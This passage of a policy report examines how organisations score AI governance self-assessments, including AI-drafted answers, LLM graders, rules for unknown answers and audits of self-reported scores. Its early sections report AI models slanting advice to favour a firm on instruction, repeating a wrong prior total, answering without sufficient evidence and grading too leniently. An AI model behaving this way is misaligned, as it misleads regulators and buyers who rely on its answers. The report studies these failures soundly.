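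On both platforms that Kekatos and colleagues inspected, users can also instruct the assistant to favour their company. The researchers suggest putting ten questions to the model twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to advise the firm favourably, and measuring the difference. They have not run this test either. A user who gives such an instruction is slanting the answers, as people do without AI, but the software also supplies fluent reasons for them.

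### When the records do not settle the question

Suppose the insurer's compliance manager asks an AI assistant to answer the monitoring question from the company's files, which contain the approved monitoring plan but no check reports after March. A careful assistant would notice the missing reports, which the manager might never have looked for, but a careless one would answer "yes" because it found the plan.

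Current models can decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient, if the software instructs them to. *EidosDoc* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about documents, reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly declined in 94% of such cases when instructed to say "Not enough information". At that rate, if a company's records leave 40 questions on a form unsettled, the model would still give unsupported answers to two or three of them.

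Kwon's *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) showed how much the answer field matters. Kwon gave six models a note from an earlier session that contained a wrong total but not the prices needed to recalculate it, told them which part was wrong, and asked for the total. One version let the models answer "insufficient", while the other required them to enter a number.

| Model | Gave a wrong total when "insufficient" was allowed | Repeated the old wrong total when a number was mandatory |
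|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

No model produced the old total when the note was empty, so the models were copying it from the note, not guessing. In governance, the closest equivalent is last year's form with a "yes" and no supporting documents. The models were solving arithmetic problems, so the percentages may not carry over to governance forms. However, neither CYBERFORT nor CYBER-BRIDGE includes "don't know" among its four answers. CYBERFORT also runs on Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as the Llama model that did badly even when it could decline to answer.

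An earlier answer in the conversation can also discourage a model from admitting doubt. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that, when the evidence was neutral, a confident earlier reply from the assistant made Google's Gemma decline to answer 32 percentage points less often and OpenAI's gpt-oss 7 points less often. When a user instead insisted on a claim and asked for confirmation, gpt-oss declined 41 points more often. The insistence may have mattered less than the request to confirm. If so, "Do the records confirm this?" would be a better instruction for drafting software than "Write the answer", though nobody appears to have tested this on compliance forms.

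Adding a "don't know" option does not ensure that a model uses it when it should. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, with an option to abstain. The models answered each question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Ideally, they would abstain only when the correct answer was missing. Removing it raised abstention by just 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. When the correct answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for Astra.

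The models had to answer from memory, so gaps in their scientific knowledge explain part of this failure. A model with access to a company's records should do better. Still, the number of "don't know" answers on an AI-drafted form may depend more on which model the software company chose than on what the records contain. A regulator comparing two companies' "don't know" answers would need to know whether they used the same tool.

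### Models that grade the answers

AI can also check a self-assessment. In June 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body that runs a public registry of cloud providers' security self-assessments, launched Valid-AI-ted, a tool that uses a language model to grade each answer against the Alliance's guidance and sends the provider a private report. Providers that pass get a badge to display. Members can resubmit as often as they like, and non-members up to ten times.

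The Cloud Security Alliance says that the quality of answers in its registry varied widely, and the tool can help by rewarding complete, specific answers over vague ones. But a provider can also improve its grade by rewriting an answer without changing the control, and the report shows which answers to rewrite. Even without that help, repeated attempts make an inadequate submission more likely to pass. If it had a 5% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, it would pass at least once in eleven attempts 43% of the time.

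The Cloud Security Alliance calls the tool accurate, but its announcement includes no test of accuracy. In *Valid-AI-ted*, its chief executive, Reavis (2025), expects buyers to filter providers by score and describes checking live evidence, such as system logs, as a future aim. The Alliance now offers the same grading for AI services. Its *AI Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire* has a section where respondents justify their answers and provide evidence, which gives the model more to examine. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company can earn the badge without a third-party audit, so buyers would be mistaken to take the badge as proof that the controls exist.

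*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the best accuracy test of a similar task. A model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, and some excerpts broke specific articles of the EU's AI Act. Three people with legal training and ten language models rated each excerpt's compliance from one to five. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.863 for agreement with the experts' median rating and was within one point of it on all but seven excerpts.

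Some of the models were too generous. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher rating than the median expert on 54.2% of excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%, even though the instructions were meant to prevent this. GPT-5 was very slightly stricter than the experts on average. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its bias but made its ratings less accurate on the other measures. The experts also disagreed with each other, and two of them leaned strongly in opposite directions, so a perfect score was not realistic.

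Marino and colleagues used fictional systems, so they could test whether a model judges a description as a lawyer would, but not whether it notices that a description is false. If an insurer had stopped its monthly checks but submitted a well-written account of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lawyers would probably both give it a good rating. To discover the problem, the reviewer would need the reports from those checks, or someone would have to verify a sample of the answers.

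A checking model also needs to handle missing evidence. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models, including some from the old Llama 2 family, on comparing financial reports with accounting rules. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", but none ever chose "unclear". A grader that behaved this way on a governance form would mark every gap in the evidence as a pass or a fail, and the company's score would depend on which it picked.

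## Should an unknown be scored as a risk?

Once a form records a "don't know", someone has to decide what it does to the score. Suppose an organisation answers 20 questions, each about one control. It reports that 12 of the controls exist and three do not, and it doesn't know about the other five. The score depends heavily on the scoring rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Assumed chance that an unknown control exists |
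|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the unknowns out | 12 ÷ 15 | 80% | 80% |
| Give half credit | 14.5 ÷ 20 | 72.5% | 50% |
| Assume the worst | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% | 0% |
| Report a range | 12 ÷ 20 to 17 ÷ 20 | 60% to 85% | No assumption |

If each unknown control has a probability *p* of existing, the organisation's expected score is (12 + 5*p*) ÷ 20, and the first three rules amount to different guesses about *p*. Leaving the unknowns out is also a guess, because it gives the same score as assuming that unknown controls exist as often as controls whose status is known.

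The choice of rule can also change a ranking. A second organisation with 14 controls, six gaps and no unknowns scores 70% under every rule. It ranks above the first organisation under worst-case scoring, but below it under half credit or when the unknowns are left out.

### The case for each rule

One option is to leave unknowns out of the score, as pollsters do when they report results only among people who gave an opinion. The argument for this is that an organisation shouldn't lose points because one respondent lacked information. This is reasonable if the unknown controls resemble the known ones, for instance because the respondent ran out of time at question 15. More often, the controls that nobody can account for are probably the most likely to be missing, since a working control usually leaves records or takes up somebody's time. The rule also rewards ignorance, because an organisation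 that can vouch for four controls and marks the other 16 as unknown would score 100%.

Half credit puts the score in the middle of the possible range, which limits the largest possible error. In the example, it can be wrong by at most 12.5 points, while worst-case scoring can be wrong by 25. None of the AI questionnaires described so far uses half credit for unknowns, although the Australian index uses it for plans. A more elaborate version estimates each missing value from the available information. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a public database of software flaws. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that the agency approximated the ratings of 13,000 flaws published before November 2005 because some of the data were missing. Estimates like these suit research on a whole sector, but they are less useful to an official deciding about one system, because each control either exists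 or doesn't.

That official has the best reason to assume the worst, because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. If letting an unsafe system go live does nine times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the official should act as if a control is missing unless they are at least 90% sure that it exists. A respondent's "don't know" gives them far less certainty than that.

Reporting a range requires no assumption about the unknowns. Economists call such ranges worst-case bounds, and Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should report them before adding assumptions about missing answers. A range also shows when the unknowns matter. The organisation in the example would pass at a 50% pass mark and fail at 90%, whether or not the unknown controls exist. At 70%, it would pass only if at least two of the five unknown controls exist, so someone should check them.

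A range covers only the unknowns that respondents admit to. If the organisation had guessed "yes" five times, it would have reported 85% with no range, and looked better governed and better informed.

### Where scorers assume the worst

Computer security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which a non-profit called FIRST maintains. Much of the information needed for a rating is often missing, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, deals with this in several ways:

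- If there is no reliable information on whether attackers are using the flaw, the calculation assumes that they are.
- If the user has not said how important the affected computer is to their organisation, it assumes the highest importance. FIRST calls this a "reasonable worst case".
- If the user has not said how their own set-up differs from the usual one, it keeps the general rating.
- A further group of optional details, such as how hard it is to recover from an attack, never affects the score, whether or not anyone fills them in.

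One of the optional details covers physical safety, and FIRST warns that a missing value there does not mean the flaw is harmless to people.

The first rule is the most useful one for governance forms because it distinguishes not knowing from having looked and found nothing. A user who has checked for reports of attacks and for public attack code, and found neither, can enter "Unreported", which lowers the score. A user without reliable information has to leave the value as "Not Defined", and the flaw then scores the same as one that attackers are already exploiting. FIRST makes users responsible for finding this information, and the rule gives them a reason to do it.

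NIST follows a similar policy in its database. When a software maker announces a flaw but refuses to give details, NIST assumes the worst about whatever is missing. If the maker gives no details at all, the flaw gets a 10.0, the highest rating. A maker that thinks the rating is unfair can later explain the flaw to NIST and ask for a lower one.

The drawback is that a reader can't tell from a score of 10.0 whether a flaw is disastrous or just undocumented. A security team that works down its list from the top will therefore spend some of its time on minor flaws whose makers disclosed little.

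Some indices also treat missing information as a zero. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, checks AI developers against 100 indicators and gives a point only for information that the developer has disclosed. The Global Health Security Index rates how well countries are prepared for epidemics and gives no credit for a capacity without public evidence. The rule suits the first index better, because a developer that keeps its testing secret is not transparent, however good the testing is. The second index can underrate a country that has excellent laboratories but a poor government website.

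In all these cases, people score someone else's product or policy. A software maker that withholds details cannot give its own flaw a lower rating in NIST's database. The rule is harder to apply to self-assessments, because a respondent can avoid a worst-case score by ticking "yes".

### Canada's lowest-score rule

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells users of its Algorithmic Impact Assessment to "select the lowest score option" for any question they can't answer. An earlier edition of the instructions, from when the tool had 85 questions instead of 106, contained the same rule. Whether the rule is cautious depends on which half of the form the question is in.

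The risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. The mitigation questions, which cover safeguards and consultation, add up to at most 77. Mitigation has only one effect on the result. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which takes 62 of them, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level:

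| Level | Score | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | Little to none |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate |
| III | 51% to 75% | High |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high |

On risk questions, the lowest option is the most favourable one. Suppose a department scores 80 points on the questions that it can answer, and the true answers to the others would add 20 more. Under the secretariat's rule the department reports 80 points, or 47%, and the system is in Level II. With the true answers it would have 100 points, or 59%, and be in Level III. (This assumes that the project does not earn the deduction.)

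On mitigation questions, the lowest option is usually "no", so the rule works like worst-case scoring. A project with a raw score of 90 and 64 mitigation points earns the deduction, which lowers its score to 76.5 (45%) and puts it in Level II. If the respondent doesn't know whether safeguards worth six points are in place, the mitigation score falls to 58 and the project loses the deduction. Its score is then 90 (53%), which puts it in Level III.

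The rule treats unknown mitigation answers cautiously and unknown risk answers leniently, but the cautious part has less influence. The mitigation deduction can move a project from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is between about 86 and 100, and similar ranges exist near the other two boundaries. Outside those ranges, unknown mitigation answers do not change the level, whereas unknown risk answers can lower the score of any project.

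It also takes only a few unknown answers to make the 20-point difference in the first example. The 16 questions about data account for 55 of the 169 points, almost a third. The secretariat's current questionnaire has no public list of points per answer, but departments publish their completed assessments, which show the points. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, made with an older version of the tool, the department got four points each for using personal information, drawing on several data sources and connecting to other IT systems. At four points each, five unknown answers would be enough.

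#### When the rule asks for a false yes

Some questions in the risk half are about controls. Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) reproduces the questionnaire, and the section on the system includes questions about whether the department has made someone accountable for it and whether there is a process for granting and revoking access. Points in this section raise the impact score, so if these questions carry any points, they presumably go to "no". A respondent who does not know whether anyone is accountable, and who follows the instruction, would then have to answer "yes".

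In the older version, both questions were in the mitigation half, where the same instruction led to "no". The designers moved them to the risk half, apparently without reconsidering how the rule for unknowns would affect them. Another question, already in the risk half, asks whether the department has verified that it collects only the personal information it needs. In the published assessment, answering "yes" to it added no points.

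#### The "unsure" options

The 2025 questionnaire lets respondents say they don't know on five questions. They can answer "unsure" when asked whether the training and testing data represent the people the system serves, whether biases in the training data could lead to discrimination, and, in two separate questions, whether the department will consult the people the system affects. They can answer "unknown" when asked what proportion of clients the system will apply to. In each case they have to explain why.

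The bias question is the best designed of the five because respondents who answer "no" must also describe how they confirmed that there are no biases. An unfounded "no" therefore takes about as much work as an honest "unsure". Most of the other questions don't offer "unsure" as an answer. The one on monitoring for changes in performance, for example, offers only "yes" and "no".

The secretariat's instruction does not mention these five options. A respondent who is unsure about bias could tick "unsure" or follow the instruction and pick whichever answer scores lowest.

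#### What a lower level saves

The table shows three of the safeguards that depend on the level, in the wording that Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out ahead of the amendment of June 2025:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
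| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

In the first example, then, the 20 unknown points determine whether software can decide someone's case without a human making the final decision, and whether the head of the department has to approve the system.

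The boundary between Levels I and II also matters because peer review is mandatory from Level II upwards, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms. The 2024 text asks reviewers to examine the assessment as well as the system, so an outside expert might well notice a "no" that means "we never found out". But a system kept in Level I by its unknown answers does not require peer review, so the check can miss the cases where the rule did the most damage.

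The published assessment shows how close a project can come to that boundary. Employment and Social Development Canada, which handles employment insurance, had trained a model to sort a backlog of benefit recalculations so that officers could focus on those likely to change what someone receives. The project scored 30 points out of a then maximum of 126, or 24%. That put it in Level I, which at the time required no expert review or public notice. One more four-point answer would have raised it to 27% and Level II. The department may have known every answer, but a reader can't tell, because the published form would look the same if one of the "no" answers had been a guess.

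#### Why the secretariat might prefer the rule

The secretariat gives no reason for its instruction, but one defence is plausible. Departments first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when they have decided little. If every open question counted as a high risk, a large share of new projects would start in Level III or IV because their design was unfinished. The second assessment, before production, should correct the first.

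This defence is weaker than it looks, because the instruction is the same for both assessments. A low provisional level can also cause more problems than a high one. The first result guides which safeguards the team builds, and dropping a planned human check is easier than redesigning a nearly finished system to include one.

For *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a 2024 World Privacy Forum article, Kaye interviewed two officials who oversaw the tool. One of them, Benoit Deshaies, acknowledged that the assessments vary in quality and thought that working with his team made them more robust. Departments could get help from his team with unknown answers, but they have no obligation to do so.

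The secretariat could fix most of the problem by changing one sentence, so that respondents choose the highest-scoring option when a risk answer is unknown and the lowest-scoring option when a mitigation answer is unknown. Unknowns would then be scored cautiously in both halves of the form. The project in the first example would be in Level III until the department found that it belonged lower.

### The incentive to guess

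A cautious rule penalizes respondents for admitting uncertainty. If "yes" earns a point and "don't know" earns nothing, a respondent who isn't sure has a reason to say "yes". A simple model shows how strong that reason is.

Let a "yes" earn 1 point and a "don't know" earn *s* points. The respondent thinks there is a probability *p* that the control exists. An auditor checks the answer with probability *a*. If the auditor finds that a "yes" was false, the organisation loses the point and a further *F* points.

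If the respondent says "yes", there are three possible results:

- The control exists, and the organisation keeps its point. The probability is *p*.
- The control does not exist and nobody checks, so the organisation keeps its point anyway. The probability is (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).
- The control does not exist and the auditor finds out, so the organisation ends up with −*F*. The probability is (1 − *p*)*a*.

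Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them up gives an expected value of 1 − (1 − *p*)*a*(1 + *F*). Admitting ignorance therefore pays only if

*s* ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)*a*(1 + *F*)

Under worst-case scoring, a "don't know" earns no points, so *s* is 0. If the respondent thinks the control is as likely as not to exist, and the auditor checks one answer in ten, the penalty *F* for a caught false yes must be at least 19 times what a true yes earns to remove the incentive to guess yes. On a form with 20 questions, that is nearly the maximum score.

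Even cancelling the whole score might not be enough. The organisation in the example has 12 genuine controls, so it would lose 12 points. With that penalty, the auditor would have to check about 15% of the answers before the organisation did better by answering honestly.

Rules that are more generous to unknowns need smaller penalties. Leaving the unknowns out corresponds to an *s* of about 0.8 in the example, because it treats an unknown control like an average known one. With *p* still at 0.5, the smallest penalties that make honesty pay are:

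| Chance that the auditor checks an answer | Worst-case scoring | Half credit | Unknowns left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99 | 49 | 19 |
| 10% | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If nobody ever checks, no penalty is large enough, and "don't know" would have to earn as much as "yes".

Generous rules, which the table seems to favour, create two bad incentives. First, an organisation that knows a control is missing gets nothing for an honest "no", but half a point under half credit for pretending not to know. Second, organisations have less reason to investigate unknowns. Investigating one replaces *s* points with an average of *p* points, so under half credit it raises the expected score only if the control is more likely to exist than not. If unknowns are left out, the chance that the control exists must be above roughly 80%.

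Worst-case scoring is the only one of the three point-scoring rules under which finding out the answer can never worsen the score. Under Canada's rule, finding out the answer to a risk question can never improve the score and may raise the impact level. A department that wants a low level therefore has no reason to look for the answer, apart from its general duty to fill in the form accurately.

The model exaggerates the problem in some ways, because it assumes respondents care only about points. Many people would refuse to claim a control they doubted. In the randomised response studies where researchers knew the truth about each person, about half the respondents answered honestly under ordinary questioning. But someone who thinks a control probably exists may not regard "yes" as a lie. The penalty needed also rises with the respondent's confidence, reaching 99 points at *p* = 0.9 and a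 one-in-ten chance of a check. That matters less, because nine in ten of those "yes" answers would be true.

Few AI questionnaires come with penalties or checks of this size, though the American government has pursued defence contractors over false cybersecurity scores. Canadian departments must be ready to show documentary evidence on request, so the chance of a check is above zero. The penalty is vaguer. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 version of the directive, non-compliance could lead to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The text proposed for the 2025 amendment has no such section, perhaps because other policies cover the matter. A respondent would have very little information for estimating *F*.

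### A duty to find out

Another answer is to leave unknowns out of the score. The organisation would report the number of unknowns separately and would have to find out the answers by a set date.

Reporting unknowns as a separate number is useful because worst-case scoring hides important differences. An organisation with 12 controls and eight known gaps scores 60%, as does one with 12 controls, three known gaps and five unknowns. The first needs to build eight controls, while the second should start by asking colleagues about the five unknowns. Reporting the second result as "12 yes, 3 no, 5 unknown" makes this clear and is almost as easy to read as a percentage.

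It does not remove the incentive to guess. Customers and journalists will still rank organisations by the number of "yes" answers, and a published count of unknowns could embarrass a company more than a lower score would. The duty to find out can even strengthen the incentive. If the effort of looking into an unknown is as unwelcome to the respondent as losing 0.3 of a point, the penalty needed in the main example rises from 19 to 25, unless a "yes" also brings a follow-up question.

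Some unknowns will also remain after any deadline. A supplier may refuse to answer, or an organisation may have set no goals to measure the system against, as the Dutch auditors found. At some point an official has to decide whether the system can go live with five answers still missing.

So an answer that is still unknown at the deadline needs a default score, and the worst case is the best candidate. By then the organisation has had a fair chance to find out, which answers the main objection to worst-case scoring. Also, nobody should rely on a control that the organisation couldn't locate in six months.

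For the Canadian project with 80 known points and five unknown answers worth four points each, this would work in two stages. At the design stage, the department would publish a range of 47% to 59%, describe the system as "Level II or III", and plan for Level III. Before production, any risk question still open would get its highest score. If the department had ruled out three of the five risks by then, the other two would bring the total to 88 points, or 52%, which is still Level III. Ruling out four would bring the total to 84 points, which is Level II. The department would therefore know in advance that it had to rule out at least four of the risks to reach the lower level.

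Organisations would again be tempted to guess just before the deadline, when a "don't know" starts to lose a point. But their earlier doubt would already be on record, so an auditor could concentrate on answers that changed from "don't know" to a favourable one in the last few weeks. Checking half of those, instead of a tenth of all answers, would cut the penalty needed to deter guessing from 19 points to three.

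## How do self-assessed scores compare with independent audits?

Nobody seems to have published both self-assessed and audited AI governance scores for the same organisations. Existing AI audits checked narrower claims, such as whether an agency's list of its AI systems is complete. Auditors found many errors, and when they could explain one, the reason was usually that staff did not know a rule applied to them. Cybersecurity has a longer history of checking self-assessed scores. Some of those scores were very wrong, but the best-known cases are also the worst, so they are a poor guide to a typical respondent.

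### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or decide on promotions. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results on its website. In practice, the employer makes the first judgement about whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an employer uses a tool in any of these ways.

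The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. City officials had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems concerned the quality and independence of the bias audits, their data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

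The auditors found 17 potential violations among the 32 companies, but one company could account for several of them, so this does not mean that 17 companies broke the law. The city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to commit to investigating all 17, so most may never be confirmed or ruled out.

Both sets of officials were reading documents that companies had already published, so the comparison is also between two reviewers, and it shows how much the findings depend on who does the review. The city's staff had not used their own formal workbook for such cases or asked the city's technology office for help, and they found one problem where better-prepared reviewers found 17.

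Neither review could identify companies that should have published a bias audit but had not, because the 32 names came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that identified companies with published audits. The city relied mainly on complaints to find the others, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The city has agreed to 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to start looking for violators without a complaint, so nobody is likely to learn soon how many employers wrongly decided that the law did not cover them.

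The comptroller has also followed up on a 2023 audit of how the city's agencies govern their own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations by April 2026. The city still relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, some risk assessments are voluntary, and there is no complete inventory. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but a record number doesn't show that the list is complete.

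### Lists of AI systems in the US government

A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law require most US federal agencies to publish a yearly list of their AI uses. These lists don't contain scores, but an agency can't report on the controls for a system it has left off. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked several of the lists.

The most detailed check covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In June 2025 the IRS listed 126 active AI uses, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit for the agency. Nearly a tenth had no status, so a reader could not tell whether the system was active, paused or still being built.

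The AI missing from the IRS's list matters more than the blanks in it. The list left out AI, some of it biometric, that the contractor ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities. It also left out several tools that the agency's criminal investigators use to gather online information for their cases. The staff responsible told the auditors that they knew about the IRS's governance process but not that it applied to AI from contractors. The investigators also said that listing their tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. The forms discussed earlier would record that as "cannot disclose", but on the IRS list the omission looked the same as having no such tools.

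GAO also compared when each use began with when it first appeared in the inventory. At least 43 uses had begun by August 2022, when the IRS published its list of 10, but did not enter the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Some of them may have been exempt from publication, and the definition of AI changed in the meantime. Even so, the first list probably covered well under half of what the agency was working on. One tool, which looks for insider threats among users of IRS systems, began in November 2022 but did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

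The Small Business Administration wrongly believed that it had no AI to report for 2021 to 2023, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026. It had been using a machine-learning system to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Officials said that nobody had asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 the agency did ask other offices and compiled an internal list of 21 uses, but never published it. When the auditors asked why, the staff who had compiled the list had left and there were no records of the decision.

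The agency's first public list, in March 2026, erred in the opposite direction. It gave 2025 operational dates for seven uses that, according to officials, were still at an early stage and had no end users yet. Errors in both directions suggest ignorance more than deliberate slanting, since an agency with something to hide would not normally report systems it is not using.

Earlier checks found a similar mix. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the first lists from 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, but only five of those 20 gave complete and accurate information for every entry. Two agencies included uses that they later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security made the same mistake with one of its two cybersecurity entries, according to FedScoop's *DHS’s initial AI inventory included a cybersecurity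 use case that wasn’t AI*. The department acknowledged that it did not check whether entries were AI.

These audits give only a minimum count of missing systems. At the IRS, GAO read documents, interviewed officials about tools that seemed to be missing, and reported examples. Auditors would also have missed any tool that no document recorded and no official mentioned. Trends in reported uses are uncertain too. Most of the roughly 40 agencies in the government's latest publication reported more uses than the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was "probably both" new uses and better reporting, "and also NASA."

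GAO has also checked risk assessments. In 2024 federal agencies had to assess the risks that AI poses to the sectors they oversee, such as water and energy. They submitted all 17 assessments, so a count of completed assessments would have shown perfect compliance. But none fully covered the six basic activities the auditors looked for, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For example, none gave a level of risk that combined how bad an event would be with how likely it was.

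The agencies were assessing other people's systems, so they are unlikely to have left parts out to make themselves look good. They had only 90 days, and the Department of Homeland Security's guidance did not fully cover the missing parts. The auditors were therefore mostly measuring the quality of that guidance.

### Registers that count only assessed systems

The Audit Office of New South Wales, Australia, examined ten state agencies that make, or could make, significant use of AI. All ten had an AI register, but four of the registers included only AI that had gone through the state's formal assurance process (*Internal controls and governance 2026*, 2026).

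The share of registered AI systems that have been assessed is therefore a worthless statistic. For those four agencies it is automatically 100%, however many unassessed systems they are running, while an agency with a complete register and a few overdue assessments would look worse.

The auditors also reviewed 15 AI projects directly. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that thirteen had been through the state's assessment and the other two were older than the assessment. Four had no cyber risk assessment. Thirteen out of 15 is a fairly good result, but the auditors could only choose from projects they knew about.

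The national tax office did much worse on a similar test. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reported that the tax office had 43 AI models of its own in production and had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of them, or about 32 models. The controls and the countries differ, but this result is a reason to doubt the Dutch figure, since nobody checked the answers of the organisations that reported risk assessments for 46% of systems.

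### When auditors asked for the evidence

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from cybersecurity, again in New South Wales. State agencies there rate their own cyber maturity every year on a five-point scale, against 20 mandatory requirements and the Essential Eight, a set of basic protections that the national cyber agency recommends. In 2021 the state's auditors asked nine agencies for evidence behind their ratings. All nine had overstated their rating on at least one of the 20 requirements, and seven could not support their ratings for the Essential Eight, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*.

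All nine agencies overstated at least one rating, but this could happen even if nine in ten ratings were right. If each rating independently had a one-in-ten chance of being too high, an agency with 20 ratings would have an 88% chance of at least one overstatement, and all nine agencies would have one about 31% of the time. A much lower rate of overstatement is hard to reconcile with the finding, since at one in twenty the chance of all nine having one falls to about 2%.

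A rating without evidence can also be true, because the agency may have the safeguard and lack the paperwork. But two of the nine agencies had reported an approved cyber security plan, and the auditors found that neither had one (FST Media). These were false yes answers that the agencies could easily have checked by looking for the document.

Seven of the nine agencies left the template's standard wording unchanged in their formal statements, even where it did not match their situation, which suggests haste. Most agencies did not claim to be excellent, and only five of 104 rated themselves at level three or above on every requirement. An organisation can therefore admit to a mediocre overall level and still overstate particular controls, so a regulator should not treat a modest score as proof that the individual answers are accurate.

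Cyber Security NSW, which collected the ratings, had announced that it would start checking them in 2020–21 but had not checked any by the time of a later audit. The state auditor said the ratings were the government's only measure of its cyber maturity, as iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value* reported. Four years after the nine-agency audit, the Audit Office of NSW's *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025) still listed a lack of independent assurance among its main concerns. Agencies also do not have to report on services that outside suppliers run for them, so even accurate answers would leave out part of the risk.

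Australia's federal government provides a counter-example. Auditors there reviewed 19 entities, two of which had rated themselves as "managing", the level that the policy required. Both could produce evidence for their rating, according to iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms*. Two cases prove little, because even if half of all such ratings were false, two picked at random would both be true a quarter of the time. More interestingly, the other 17 entities had rated themselves below the required level. The auditors had also reviewed these ratings the year before, so the entities had reason to expect another audit, which may have encouraged honest ratings.

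### Britain's switch to outside reviewers

Until 2023, British government departments assessed their own cyber security, and nobody outside the department routinely checked the answers. That year the Cabinet Office introduced GovAssure. Each department still assesses its own critical systems first, using a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre. An independent reviewer then examines the evidence and makes a separate judgement.

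Reviewers assessed 58 of 72 critical systems in the first round. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, reported in January 2025 that departments had low levels of maturity in basic controls, including tracking equipment and software, monitoring systems for attacks, and planning how to respond to one. A few months later, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that resilience was "substantially lower" than the government had expected.

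This is good evidence that the government had been too optimistic, but weaker evidence of how far departments had overstated their scores. The MPs compared the reviewers' findings with what officials had expected. Officials based that expectation partly on the earlier self-assessments, but ministers and senior officials can misread accurate answers. The new framework may also be stricter than the old one, in which case some departments' scores would have dropped without any exaggeration.

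Under GovAssure, each department assesses itself before the reviewer arrives, so the Cabinet Office should hold two judgements of the same system, made against the same framework within months of each other. The differences between them would be the best available measure of how much public bodies overrate themselves. The government does not publish results for individual departments, for security reasons, but publishing the average gap across all 58 systems would not help an attacker.

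### Two American defence contractors

The US Department of Defense requires many suppliers to score themselves on 110 security requirements and enter the result in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, so scores can range from −203 to 110.

Two companies' scores later turned out to be far too high:

| | LOGZONE | MORSECORP |
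|---|---|---|
| Score the company reported | 110 (October 2021) | 104 (January 2021) |
| Score after an outside assessment | −170 (February 2024) | −142 (July 2022) |
| Difference | 280 points | 246 points |
| Time between the two | 28 months | 18 months |

LOGZONE had claimed a perfect score. On the later assessment, it had safeguards worth 33 of the 313 points.

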